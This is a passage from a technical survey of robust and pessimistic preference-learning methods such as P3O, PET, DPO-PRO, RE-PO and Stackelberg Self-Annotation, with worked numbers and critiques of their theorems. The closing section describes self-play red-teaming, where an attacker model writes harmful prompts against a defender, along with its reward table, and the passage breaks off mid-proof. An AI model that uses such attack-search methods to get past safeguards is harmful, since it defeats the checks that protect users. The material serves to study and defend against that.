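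Their uncertainty set contains every preference function that explains the data almost as well as the best one:

```
P  =  all p for which   loss(p)  ≤  loss(best p)  +  c
```

Suppose the only data are ten comparisons of two answers, and the first answer won eight. The best estimate of its probability of winning is 0.8, and with a slack c of 0.05 the set contains every probability from about 0.66 to 0.90. With forty comparisons in the same proportions, a slack of 0.0125 corresponds to the same strength of evidence, and the range narrows to about 0.73 to 0.86. The set is widest for pairs that nobody compared, whose probability can be anything from 0 to 1, but the designer still has to reduce c as data accumulate.

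The natural pessimistic problem is then a game in which the adversary picks both the opponent and the preference function:

```
maximize over π:   the minimum over opponents π' and over p in P of   p(π, π')
```

This goes wrong in a case almost identical to the RPO example. A always beats B, and nobody has compared C with anything. The adversary can play C and choose a preference function under which C beats everything else. The policy then scores only by tying, when it also plays C, so its value is half its probability of playing C. Or the adversary can play A and choose a function under which A beats C, which leaves the policy with half its probability of playing A. The best defence against both is to play A and C half the time each, which guarantees a value of 0.25, while always playing A guarantees 0.

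Pessimism about preferences thus puts a probability of 0.5 on C, an answer that never appeared in the data. If people always prefer A to C, this policy loses to A 75 percent of the time. Pessimism about rewards avoids the problem because an unseen answer gets a low worst-case score. With preferences, the adversary can also choose the unseen answer as the opponent and assume that it beats every other answer. The only protection is for the policy to sometimes give that answer too.

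Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then play only A or B. Always playing A guarantees a value of 0.5, and playing C has no benefit because C loses to both A and B under some plausible preference function.

The general definition of coverage compares any two plausible preference functions. On the answers of covered policies, their average squared disagreement may be at most C times as large as on the data. The restricted solution then beats any covered policy with a probability of at least

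```
1/2  −  2 · √( C · ε )
```

where ε limits how much the plausible functions disagree, on average, on the data. The bound demands a lot of data. If C is 4 and ε is 0.01, it guarantees only a 10 percent chance of winning, and a guarantee of 45 percent requires an ε of about 0.00016.

### P3O in practice

Nobody can enumerate the covered policies of a language model, so the algorithm, P3O, approximates the game. It keeps a policy, a preference model and an opponent, and repeats three updates:

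1. The policy moves towards answers that beat the opponent under the current preference model, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy.
2. The preference model moves the other way, lowering the policy's chance of winning, with a penalty for departing from the original preference model on answers like those in the data.
3. The opponent becomes a moving average of past policies, which the designer can mix with the policy that produced the data.

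The set of preference functions stays fixed because it is centred on the original preference model. But the opponent is an average over the policy's own history, so the practical target changes during training. Using this average instead of the opponent's exact best reply also gives an upper bound on the intended objective. Raising that bound doesn't necessarily raise the objective, so the theorem doesn't cover P3O as people would run it.

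The team first solved the exact game by brute force for three answers, varying how often one of them appeared in the data from 0 to 20 percent. The restricted version did best when that answer was rare and truly worse. When that answer was truly better, ordinary training could do well with even a little data.

For summarization, the team tuned a 770-million-parameter policy using a 3-billion-parameter preference model. For a helpful assistant, the policy and the preference model each had 8 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the answers. P3O and PRPO, a simpler variant that uses rewards, both beat DPO and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also kept their quality during long training, while DPO's summaries got substantially worse.

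P3O also changed the assistants' style less. Assistants trained with REINFORCE wrote nearly all their answers as lists, and their answers were 40 to 50 percent longer than those of assistants trained with P3O. On summaries, the REINFORCE model became too wordy even though its KL divergence from the reference policy was smaller than the P3O model's. This is good evidence for the complaint that KL divergence measures distance rather than error.

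On the assistant task, P3O did about as well as Nash-EMA, a method that uses a preference model without pessimism, and did clearly better only when the judging criteria also included conciseness. More importantly for the theory, all the language-model runs left out the extra pull of the opponent towards the data. Gupta and colleagues reason that this pull would have changed little because the reference policy was already similar to the policy that generated the data. The tests therefore support pessimism about preferences but can't show whether restricting the opponent in this way matters for a language model.

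### A reward model trained against its own favourites

P3O has to train two models against each other, which can be unstable. Xu, Kang and colleagues avoid this by making the reward model pessimistic first and training the policy afterwards. Their method, PET, uses *rejection sampling*, another name for best-of-N selection, in place of a trained opponent:

```
minimize over r:
    average r of the best of n answers, as ranked by r
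    −  average r of reference answers
    +  β · loss of r on the preference data
```

In each round, a fixed base policy writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the current reward model ranks them. Training lowers the top answer's score relative to a reference answer, while the last term keeps the reward model consistent with the human labels. If the top answer ranked first because of an error, its score can fall with little effect on the last term, but if the labels support the answer, lowering its score makes that term worse.

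PET's objective is a fixed function of r even though the chosen answers change with every update, because picking the top answer under r is by definition the best response to r. Danskin's theorem therefore applies.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries with models of 1 billion parameters. When they picked the best of 64 summaries, the pessimistic reward raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. They then trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty:

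| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | Divergence | Without KL penalty: win rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse and the pessimistic one didn't. This large difference shows that pessimism can replace the penalty. It is only weak evidence that pessimism is better, because the gain over ordinary training with the penalty is 0.6 points. PET's policy did look stronger in direct comparisons, winning between 50.1 and 72.0 percent of the time against six alternatives. On a task of completing film reviews positively, where the true score was available, it reached 98.3 percent and DPO reached 95.0.

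The theory doesn't explain the result obtained without a penalty. The guarantee covers only policies that rejection sampling can produce, and picking the best of 64 answers can't move a policy more than about 3.2 nats from its base. The PPO policy ended up 114 nats away. The reward model had never trained against a policy that far from the base, and it isn't updated in this last step. Its pessimism must have generalized to answers unlike those it had trained on. This is encouraging, but the generalization could fail with a stronger policy or a longer run.

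### Caution for best-of-N selection

Yu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty from its scores when it picks an answer. They take the reward model's internal features for a large sample of typical answers and train a small second network to predict them. The penalty is the squared error of that prediction:

```
cautious score  =  reward  −  λ · ‖ predicted features − actual features ‖²
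```

The second network should predict well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones. Robot-learning researchers have long used such errors to reward exploration, under the name "curiosity", so Yu and colleagues call penalizing these errors "caution". Both networks are frozen when selection begins, so an answer's penalty doesn't depend on which other answers are available.

They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it there and on two harder sets: MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512:

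| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5% | 11.5 → 8.5% | 17.3 → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3% | 13.6 → 11.9% | 22.9 → 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1% | 12.3 → 10.1% | 18.5 → 11.0% |

The paper's largest headline gain, 15.5 percent, compares the best accuracy with caution to the reward model's accuracy with 512 answers. When both use 512 answers, the gain is still a substantial 9.6 points.

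On the two harder sets, the reward model was so misleading that picking the most typical answer worked better than any use of its scores. The penalty may also be detecting something simpler than reward errors. In one of the paper's examples, it rejects a wordy wrong answer, probably because the answer lacks the required format for the final number. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better formatting.

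The choice of features matters. When the second network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never rose above 74.9 percent. Larger versions of the second network roughly halved the prediction error but did slightly worse at selecting answers, perhaps because they also predicted the features of strange answers well.

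Like the reconstruction error in SCQ, this penalty measures unfamiliarity, which is only a plausible sign of error. If the reward model overrates a common kind of mistake, the penalty for that mistake will be small. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) addresses error more directly by picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. The data determine the confidence set behind that bound, and the set tightens as comparisons accumulate, but its coverage depends on the statistical model of the reward being right.

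### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Preparing for the lowest possible value can be too cautious even when the set is right. In the newsvendor example, a vendor who considers only worst-case profit orders 40 papers, which guarantees 80 dollars whatever the demand but misses 60 sales on a busy day. Ordering 80 is the best protection only if missed sales count as losses.

Wang and colleagues propose that a language model should likewise count missed opportunities, by minimizing its worst-case regret against the policy that would have been best under the same scores:

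```
worst-case value:     maximize over π   min over s of   V(π, s)

worst-case regret:    minimize over π   max over s of   [ best V under s  −  V(π, s) ]
```

Here s is any set of scores for the possible answers to a prompt whose differences from the reward model's scores add up to at most δ. Suppose the reward model scores three answers 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 2. The two criteria give very different policies:

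| Criterion | Answer scored 1.0 | Answer scored 0.8 | Answer scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

Under worst-case value, the adversary lowers the score of whichever answer the policy uses most, so the policy spreads its probability evenly across the answers, including one with a score of zero. Under worst-case regret, the adversary increases regret most by raising the score of an answer the policy rarely uses. Raising the answer scored 0.8 creates a much better alternative than raising the one scored 0, so the policy splits its probability mainly between the top two.

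Wang and colleagues prove that when the reward model ranks all answers correctly, minimizing worst-case regret gives at least as much true reward as maximizing worst-case value. With a correct ranking, however, the best policy is to pick the top answer, so hedging is unnecessary. The theorem therefore shows only that the regret criterion loses less reward when caution isn't needed, and it doesn't cover the errors that cause over-optimization.

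In the training algorithm, the correction becomes a bonus for answers that have high scores but low probability. The team tested it on a model with 500 million parameters, using one reward model for training and another as the gold standard. These are the highest gold scores each method reached, as improvements over the starting policy:

| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |
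| Average of several reward models | 0.94 |
| Average minus a variance penalty | 1.00 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO, which compares answers within a group | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 |

Worst-case value did worse than training with no pessimism at all, which supports the objection. The simple version of worst-case regret also fell short of GRPO, so the gain over ordinary training depends on the refinements in the full version. One of these spreads the bonus over several answers, and the other lets the uncertainty set grow during training:

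```
δ  =  base  +  α · KL( current policy ‖ starting policy )
```

The set therefore moves with the policy, unlike the sets in RPO, PET and the caution method. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality that bounds the reward model's average error on the policy's answers by a constant plus a multiple of the KL divergence. Because the divergence only bounds the error, a policy that moves towards answers the reward model judges accurately gets the same extra caution as one that moves equally far towards strange answers. Gupta and colleagues made the same complaint about the KL penalty.

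Each update treats δ as a constant, so training does not directly reward the policy for shrinking its own uncertainty set. A larger δ also pushes the policy to spread its probability more widely, which could move it further from the starting policy and increase δ again. The experiment shows no sign of this feedback loop, as the policy's divergence at its peak was 32.5, compared with 38.8 for GRPO.

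The full version can still over-optimize if training continues for too long, so reaching its peak score depends on knowing when to stop. The team used a gold reward model to calibrate the initial δ and tune the other settings. Developers without a trustworthy external evaluator would have to guess the stopping point and the settings.

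## Robust preference optimization under doubtful labels, 2024 to 2026

Pessimistic reward learning still relies on human preference labels to correct its estimates, and many of those labels are wrong. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that 20 to 40 percent of the pairs in modern preference datasets may have corrupted or inconsistent labels. When a label and the model disagree, either could be wrong, and robust versions of direct preference optimization (DPO) differ mainly in which one they treat as more reliable.

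### The DPO loss and its margin

DPO compares the policy with its reference on both answers in a pair:

```
margin  =  β · [ log( policy(w) / reference(w) )  −  log( policy(l) / reference(l) ) ]

loss    =  − log s,      where  s  =  1 / ( 1 + exp( −margin ) )
```

Here w is the answer the label favours, l is the other answer, and s is the model's confidence in the label. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2 gives a confidence of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. Each gradient step raises the margin in proportion to 1 − s, so the labels with the lowest confidence get the most weight.

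The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so on a pair that appears only once, DPO trains towards certainty whether or not the label is right. Every margin starts at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the "belief" in these methods is what the model has learned from the labels so far and excludes any opinion implicit in the original language model.

### Opposite treatments of a contradicted label

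KLDPO, by Xu and colleagues, and Dr. DPO, by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, sound almost identical. Both reweight the training pairs while staying within some KL divergence of the original data. But their weights run in opposite directions:

```
KLDPO weight     proportional to   exp( + loss / τ )    =   s^( −1/τ )

Dr. DPO weight   proportional to   exp( − loss / β' )   =   s^( +1/β' )
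```

KLDPO gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong, while Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs the model already gets right. Smaller values of τ and β' make the reweighting more extreme.

Suppose a dataset has an easy pair on which the model's confidence in the label is 0.9, a hard but correctly labelled pair at 0.2, and a mislabelled pair, also at 0.2. With τ and β' both at 1, the weights and the resulting pulls on the margins (the weight times 1 − s) are:

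| Pair | DPO weight | Pull | KLDPO weight | Pull | Dr. DPO weight | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Hard, correct | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Mislabelled | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Dr. DPO more than halves both the harm from the mislabelled pair and what the model learns from the hard one. KLDPO increases both by a third. Both methods treat the two pairs alike because the pairs have the same loss. Dr. DPO can favour the hard pair only if the mislabelled pair has a higher loss.

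Only KLDPO guards against a worst case in the usual sense. The adversary in Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO maximizes the likelihood of the labels, which is the best case for the model, although they describe its weights as a worst case. In their toy example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0. With β' at 0.1, the reweighting nearly removes the second pair and raises the total from −1.1 to −0.2. The Dr. DPO loss is never higher than the ordinary average loss, so it can't be an upper bound on the loss under every nearby distribution.

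The methods also behave differently when people disagree. Suppose many people compare the same two answers and 60 percent prefer A. DPO settles at a confidence of 0.60 in A, and KLDPO, with τ at 1, settles at 0.55. Dr. DPO, at its default β' of 1, moves towards certainty in A, and would do so even if only 51 percent preferred A. With β' at 0.5, Dr. DPO becomes self-confirming, even though the dataset and the reweighting rule never change. The model becomes certain of A if its initial confidence in A is above 0.4, and certain of B, against the majority, if it is below 0.4.

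The two papers address different problems. Xu and colleagues want a model to keep working when its users' preferences differ from those in the training data. The pairs the model gets wrong may reflect the preferences of later users, so ignoring them would be a mistake. In one experiment, they trained a small model on labels that mostly favored text expressing fear, then tested it as the preferred emotion shifted towards anger. DPO's scores fell considerably, while KLDPO's stayed steadier.

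An 8-billion-parameter model trained with KLDPO also scored as much as 0.75 on an instruction-following test, compared with 0.62 with DPO. On a mathematics test, it scored as much as 0.24 with KLDPO, compared with 0.03 with DPO. But a 1-billion-parameter model scored about 0.07 on the mathematics test after DPO, so part of the larger model's improvement may come from avoiding damage that DPO did. KLDPO also has a weaker theoretical guarantee, since halving the bound on its parameter error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for DPO.

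Wu and colleagues wanted resistance to wrong labels. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 40 percent of the training pairs in a set of dialogues with an assistant. Accuracy on held-out pairs was:

| Labels swapped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

The gain with no labels swapped could mean that the original data already contained errors, as Wu and colleagues suggest. It is harder to explain why GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred answers more often after training with 40 percent of the labels swapped (61.7 percent) than after training on the original labels (56.7 percent). Random swaps are an easy case for this method. Most labels remain correct and the errors follow no pattern, so a model that disagrees with a label is usually right.

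### DPO-PRO: doubt from outside the model

DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues' method, centres its chi-squared set on a preference score q that comes from outside the model. The model's own preference therefore determines only which end of the range the adversary picks. The score can be based on several people's votes, repeated queries to a language-model judge, or a reward model.

Swapping a label changes the DPO loss by exactly the size of the margin. The worst case therefore reduces to a penalty, as long as the range doesn't reach 0 or 1:

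```
robust loss  =  DPO loss averaged over q  +  √( ρ · q · (1 − q) ) · | margin |
```

Kim and colleagues interpret the second term as a penalty on overconfidence, because it penalizes a large margin most when the score is ambiguous. The penalty is the same whether the model favors the right response or the wrong one. It also depends on how ambiguous the score is, not how accurate it is, so it disappears when a judge repeats the same mistake every time and produces a score of 0 or 1.

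In the first experiment, the team took scores from a reward model for UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and mixed in noise:

```
noisy score  =  (1 − α) · score  +  α · (1 − score)
```

With α at 0.3, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.66. With α at 0.6, which they call high noise, it becomes 0.42. The high-noise setting therefore reverses every preference that isn't a tie, and leaves it only a fifth as strong. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones:

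| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO beat DPO only when most of the evidence was wrong. At that noise level, every score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and with ρ at 0.1 the best margin for every such pair is exactly zero, so DPO-PRO did better there by learning almost nothing. Dr. DPO had the best result when most of the evidence was right and the worst when most of it was wrong, as expected from its weights.

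DPO-PRO did somewhat better when scored by a reward model instead of GPT-4o-mini. It won 32.6 percent of comparisons without noise at the smallest radius, against 29.8 percent for DPO, but all its versions still trailed DPO with α at 0.3.

The second experiment was based on a programme in which health workers phone a limited number of mothers each week. A language model turned requests, such as prioritizing young, low-income mothers, into reward functions, which are formulas that determine who gets the calls. A language-model judge voted ten times on each of 9,500 pairs of formulas. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3 percent of comparisons with the dataset's formulas, while DPO won 55.0 percent. With noise added at α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9 percent and DPO won 45.0 percent.

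Resistance to noise could explain why DPO-PRO lost less than DPO, but not why its win rate nearly doubled. The win rate may have risen because the noise made the penalty apply to pairs with ten identical votes. Without added noise, these pairs have a score of 0 or 1, so they carry no penalty and the model can become certain about them. Adding noise moves a score of 1 to 0.7, which lowers the best confidence for such a pair to 0.56.

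Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) found much smaller differences in a later version of the work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. They used a smaller language model and also scored the formulas with a human-designed reward. On this measure, DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797 without added noise, depending on the radius, compared with 5,465 for DPO. With noise, DPO-PRO scored between 5,791 and 5,905, compared with 5,707 for DPO.

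The judge's win rates were mixed. At the radius from the first version, DPO-PRO won 17.7 percent of comparisons without noise and DPO won 15.4 percent, so the earlier 20-point loss didn't recur, but the 19-point gain under noise shrank to half a point. Every method earned more ground-truth reward with noise than without it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were unreliable from the start, and that extra noise discouraged overfitting to them.

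### Rankings of several answers

Some datasets rank several answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends DPO to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, let an adversary replace a share ρ of the observed ranking with any other:

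```
robust loss  =  (1 − ρ) · loss( observed ranking )  +  ρ · loss( worst ranking )
```

The worst ranking lists the answers in ascending order of the model's current scores, so finding it doesn't require a search, even though ten answers have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the observed ranking puts them in that order, the observed ranking's loss is 0.72 and the reversed ranking's is 3.72. With ρ at 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87.

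If the observed ranking is the reverse of the model's, the two losses are equal and the adversary has no effect. The method therefore limits the model's confidence when its ranking matches the labels, but never discounts labels that contradict that ranking. The set is always centred on the observed ranking, and ρ is the same for every list, however close the answers were in quality.

The team corrupted training rankings of four answers in two ways, by swapping the two answers with the closest scores or by moving a worse answer to the top. The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter model's rankings then matched clean ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation:

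| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Listwise, ρ = 0 | Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Listwise, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Close pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong top answer in 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong top answer in all | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

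A small radius helped in every corrupted case, though often by very little, and doubling it removed the benefit. KLDPO did better than DPO when the errors were minor and worse when they were blatant. Blatant errors tend to have the highest losses, so they get the most weight.

The guarantees depend on where the answers come from. If the lists are fixed in advance and the policy has a simple log-linear form, the robust loss is convex. Training then approaches the best possible model, and halving the remaining gap takes about four times as much data. If the current policy writes the answers, the loss is no longer convex, and the proof shows only that training reaches a point where small changes bring little improvement. That point may be far from the best possible model. The bound on the number of steps also grows at least 64-fold when lists go from two answers to four.

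The objective also changes when the policy generates its own candidates. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10 percent of the time and a bad one 90 percent, and the policy generates a list of two answers per prompt. If the policy always gives the good answer, it has to rank two identical answers, and its loss is 0.69. If it gives each answer half the time, many lists contain one of each, which it ranks easily, and the average loss falls to 0.40. In principle, training can therefore favour lists that are easy to rank over lists of good answers.

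The experiments show no clear sign of this. With four answers per prompt from the 8-billion-parameter model, a radius of 0.05 raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's from 23.8 to 28.9 percent. A radius of 0.02 left it almost unchanged, at 24.2 percent. Lists of two answers reached 27.7 percent with a radius of 0.05, so the longer lists added little.

### Robust Nash alignment

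In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues also define the centre of the uncertainty set independently of the policy. They use a table of preference probabilities for every pair of answers, estimated from comparisons. Users choose the radius, which limits the total KL divergence across the whole table. DPO-PRO instead sets a separate limit for each pair.

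Suppose the estimated preferences are all 0.60 and the adversary's budget is 0.1. The adversary can lower one preference to 0.38 or five to almost exactly 0.50, so it can concentrate on the comparisons that matter most to the current policy. As in P3O, the policy also faces the opponent that does best against it. This is meant to protect against what the paper calls fragile consensus, in which a policy relies on slim majorities that a small estimation error could reverse.

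Solving this game exactly is computationally hard in general. The algorithm solves an easier game whose value is never higher, so its result is a lower bound on the original game's value, though it may be a loose one. With the radius and the weight on the KL penalty both at 0.1, in theory the gap could be as large as 0.25 on a scale where win rates run from 0 to 1.

In small games with known preferences, the robust policy had a better worst-case value on every prompt than NashMD, which uses no uncertainty set. Outside judges preferred the robust policy's summaries in five of six configurations. The paper says its experiments illustrate the method and don't verify any guarantee.

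### RE-PO: the model estimates whether a label is correct

When a dataset has only one vote per pair, the model's own estimate is a tempting substitute for a second opinion. *ROPO* (2024) uses it to reduce the influence of uncertain pairs and filter some of them out. RE-PO keeps every pair and estimates how likely each label is to be correct. It combines the model's confidence in the label, s, with an estimate η of how often that annotator is right:

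```
odds that the label is correct  =  [ s / (1 − s) ]  ·  [ η / (1 − η) ]
```

The resulting probability becomes the target for the model's confidence, and its average over an annotator's labels becomes that annotator's new η. The two updates alternate throughout training. If η is 0.9 and the model's confidence in a label is 0.05, the label has a 32 percent chance of being correct, so the target favours the other answer.

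Cao and colleagues say that this flips the direction of training for a wrong label. With a reliable annotator it doesn't, because the target of 0.32 is still above the current confidence of 0.05, and the update moves the model towards the label. The pull only gets weaker. The next table compares it with the other methods, with τ and β' at 1 and with weights scaled so that a pair at 0.50 has a weight of 1 in KLDPO and Dr. DPO:

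| Model's confidence in the label | DPO | KLDPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.50 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 49.50 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The direction flips once η falls below 0.5, because RE-PO then counts the annotator's labels as evidence for the opposite answer. This could happen even to annotators who are right. Suppose 70 percent of labels come from people who always prefer short answers and 30 percent from people who always prefer long ones, and the model learns only the probability that short is better. DPO would settle at 0.70. RE-PO, starting from 0.5 with a reliability of 0.9 for both groups, reaches 0.98 after five rounds of exact updates and by then estimates the minority's reliability at 0.05. The method assumes that every pair has one correct answer, so it treats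 a difference in taste as error.

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point if the model's preferences are perfectly calibrated. This assumption is essential because, if every preference in the model were reversed, the same calculation would assign a reliability of 20 percent to an annotator who is right 80 percent of the time. The labels would fit this reversed solution equally well, so only the starting point can make the correct one more likely.

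The authors acknowledge that a badly misaligned initial model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as correct. This risk is smaller with the DPO loss, because every confidence starts at exactly 0.5 and training initially follows the labels. SimPO and CPO, two other losses that RE-PO can modify, compare the model's raw probabilities without a reference model, so the original model's biases affect training from the first step.

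RE-PO improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight combinations of four losses and two models, by between 1.3 and 7.0 points. Ordinary label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight. The largest gain, with the DPO loss on Mistral-7B, depended on the initial reliability setting. RE-PO scored 35.5 percent with a setting of 0.9 but only about 31 percent with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, compared with 28.5 percent for DPO and 29.7 percent for label smoothing. On a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO's gains over DPO were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

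To test the reliability estimates, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors to copies of the data. The estimates followed the true error rates closely, even though the model wasn't perfectly calibrated. This is good evidence that RE-PO can measure carelessness, but little evidence that it can detect errors many annotators share, since the model would learn those errors and then rate the people who make them as reliable.

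### Stackelberg Self-Annotation: the model supplies the labels

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, start with only 2,000 outside labels. After DPO on these, the model writes answers to new prompts, ranks them by its own implicit reward, and trains on the rankings for three rounds. An adversary is meant to keep errors in the rankings from spreading. It can shift the model's margins by up to ε on average, so the uncertainty set is centred on the model's current margins.

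For DPO's loss, that protection has no effect in the exact case. The loss can rise by at most one unit for each unit by which a margin falls, and Chu and colleagues cite a theorem that the worst-case loss is

```
average DPO loss  +  ε
```

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which model minimizes it. For two pairs with margins of 2 and −1, setting ε to 0.01 raises the average loss from 0.72 to 0.73 but doesn't change the gradient. The team therefore limits the margins to a fixed range and approximates the loss with straight segments, partly to obtain weights for individual pairs. Any benefit over plain DPO on the same labels must come from these changes.

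The set is also too small to cover many wrong labels. Reversing a pair with a margin of 2 moves its margin to −2, a distance of 4. With ε at 0.01, the recommended default, the adversary could do this to only one pair in 400. The model also labels the answer it already favors as the better one, so training on a new label enlarges the existing margin whether or not the label is right.

The paper also includes a theorem that bounds the robust policy's regret by 2ε, while DPO's can grow much larger. But it measures performance on a fixed distribution of margins with a formula that doesn't contain the policy. By that definition every policy, including DPO's, has zero regret, so the comparison doesn't hold.

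The results are nevertheless strong. These are the scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, and on MT-Bench, a test of skills such as mathematics and writing:

| Training | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on 2,000 labels | 9.0% | 6.81 | 20.6% |
| SPA, an earlier self-labelling method | 15.4% | 6.94 | 21.9% |
| Stackelberg Self-Annotation | 24.4% | 6.68 | 33.3% |

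Outside judges produced these scores, so the improvement on AlpacaEval doesn't just reflect the model's agreement with its own judgments. But Mistral's score on MT-Bench fell slightly, which suggests that its answers became more appealing without the model becoming more capable.

Most of the improvement also came without the adversary. Mistral reached 19.8 percent with ε at 0 and 23.2 percent with ε at 0.05. The 23.2 percent result used six straight segments to approximate the loss. With seven segments, the score fell to 19.1 percent, about the same as with no adversary. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to an unstable solver, but if the true worst case changes nothing, approximating it more closely could also lower the score.

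Swapping a quarter of the initial 2,000 labels lowered Mistral's score from 26.9 to 19.7 percent but raised Llama's from 33.3 to 43.7. Chu and colleagues attribute Llama's improvement to regularization. It could also mean that results vary a lot between runs, in which case the 3.4 points credited to the adversary may be due to chance.

To test directly for self-confirmation, researchers could have an outside judge relabel a sample of the model's pairs after each round, then record the model's margins on the pairs where the judge disagrees with the model. If those margins kept growing while the judge's verdicts stayed the same, the model would be reinforcing its own mistakes. A parallel run with labels from a frozen copy of the model would show whether the repeated relabelling was responsible.

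## Red-teaming by self-play, 2022 to 2026

Self-labelling lets a model influence the answers it trains on, and self-play extends that influence to the questions. *Red-teaming* means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave before outsiders find them. The simplest way is to test a finished model on a fixed list of prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues automated the search by having one language model write prompts for another. Liu and colleagues liken this to training an attacker against a defender that never changes.

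Developers can then patch the weaknesses they find and search for new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a cycle for a browser agent. Self-play combines the two steps by training the attacker and the defender at the same time, so the attacks adapt to the defender's current weaknesses.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu and colleagues in which one language model plays both sides, a separate judge model decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender's reward has one term for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If the harm term is worth 1 and the refusal term 0.5 (values chosen here for illustration), the rewards are:

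| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without refusing | +0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe, direct answer | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −0.5 |

The attacker gets the same amount with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. It also gets a bonus if its rewritten prompt matches the seed prompt in being harmful or harmless. Each role reasons before it writes, and its reasoning is hidden from the other role.

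### What the safety theorem assumes

A *Nash equilibrium* is the two-player version of a stable point, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. Their proof uses a simpler reward, which is −1 for an unsafe answer, zero for a refusal and up to 1 for a safe and useful answer:

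1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's score is −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score zero. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

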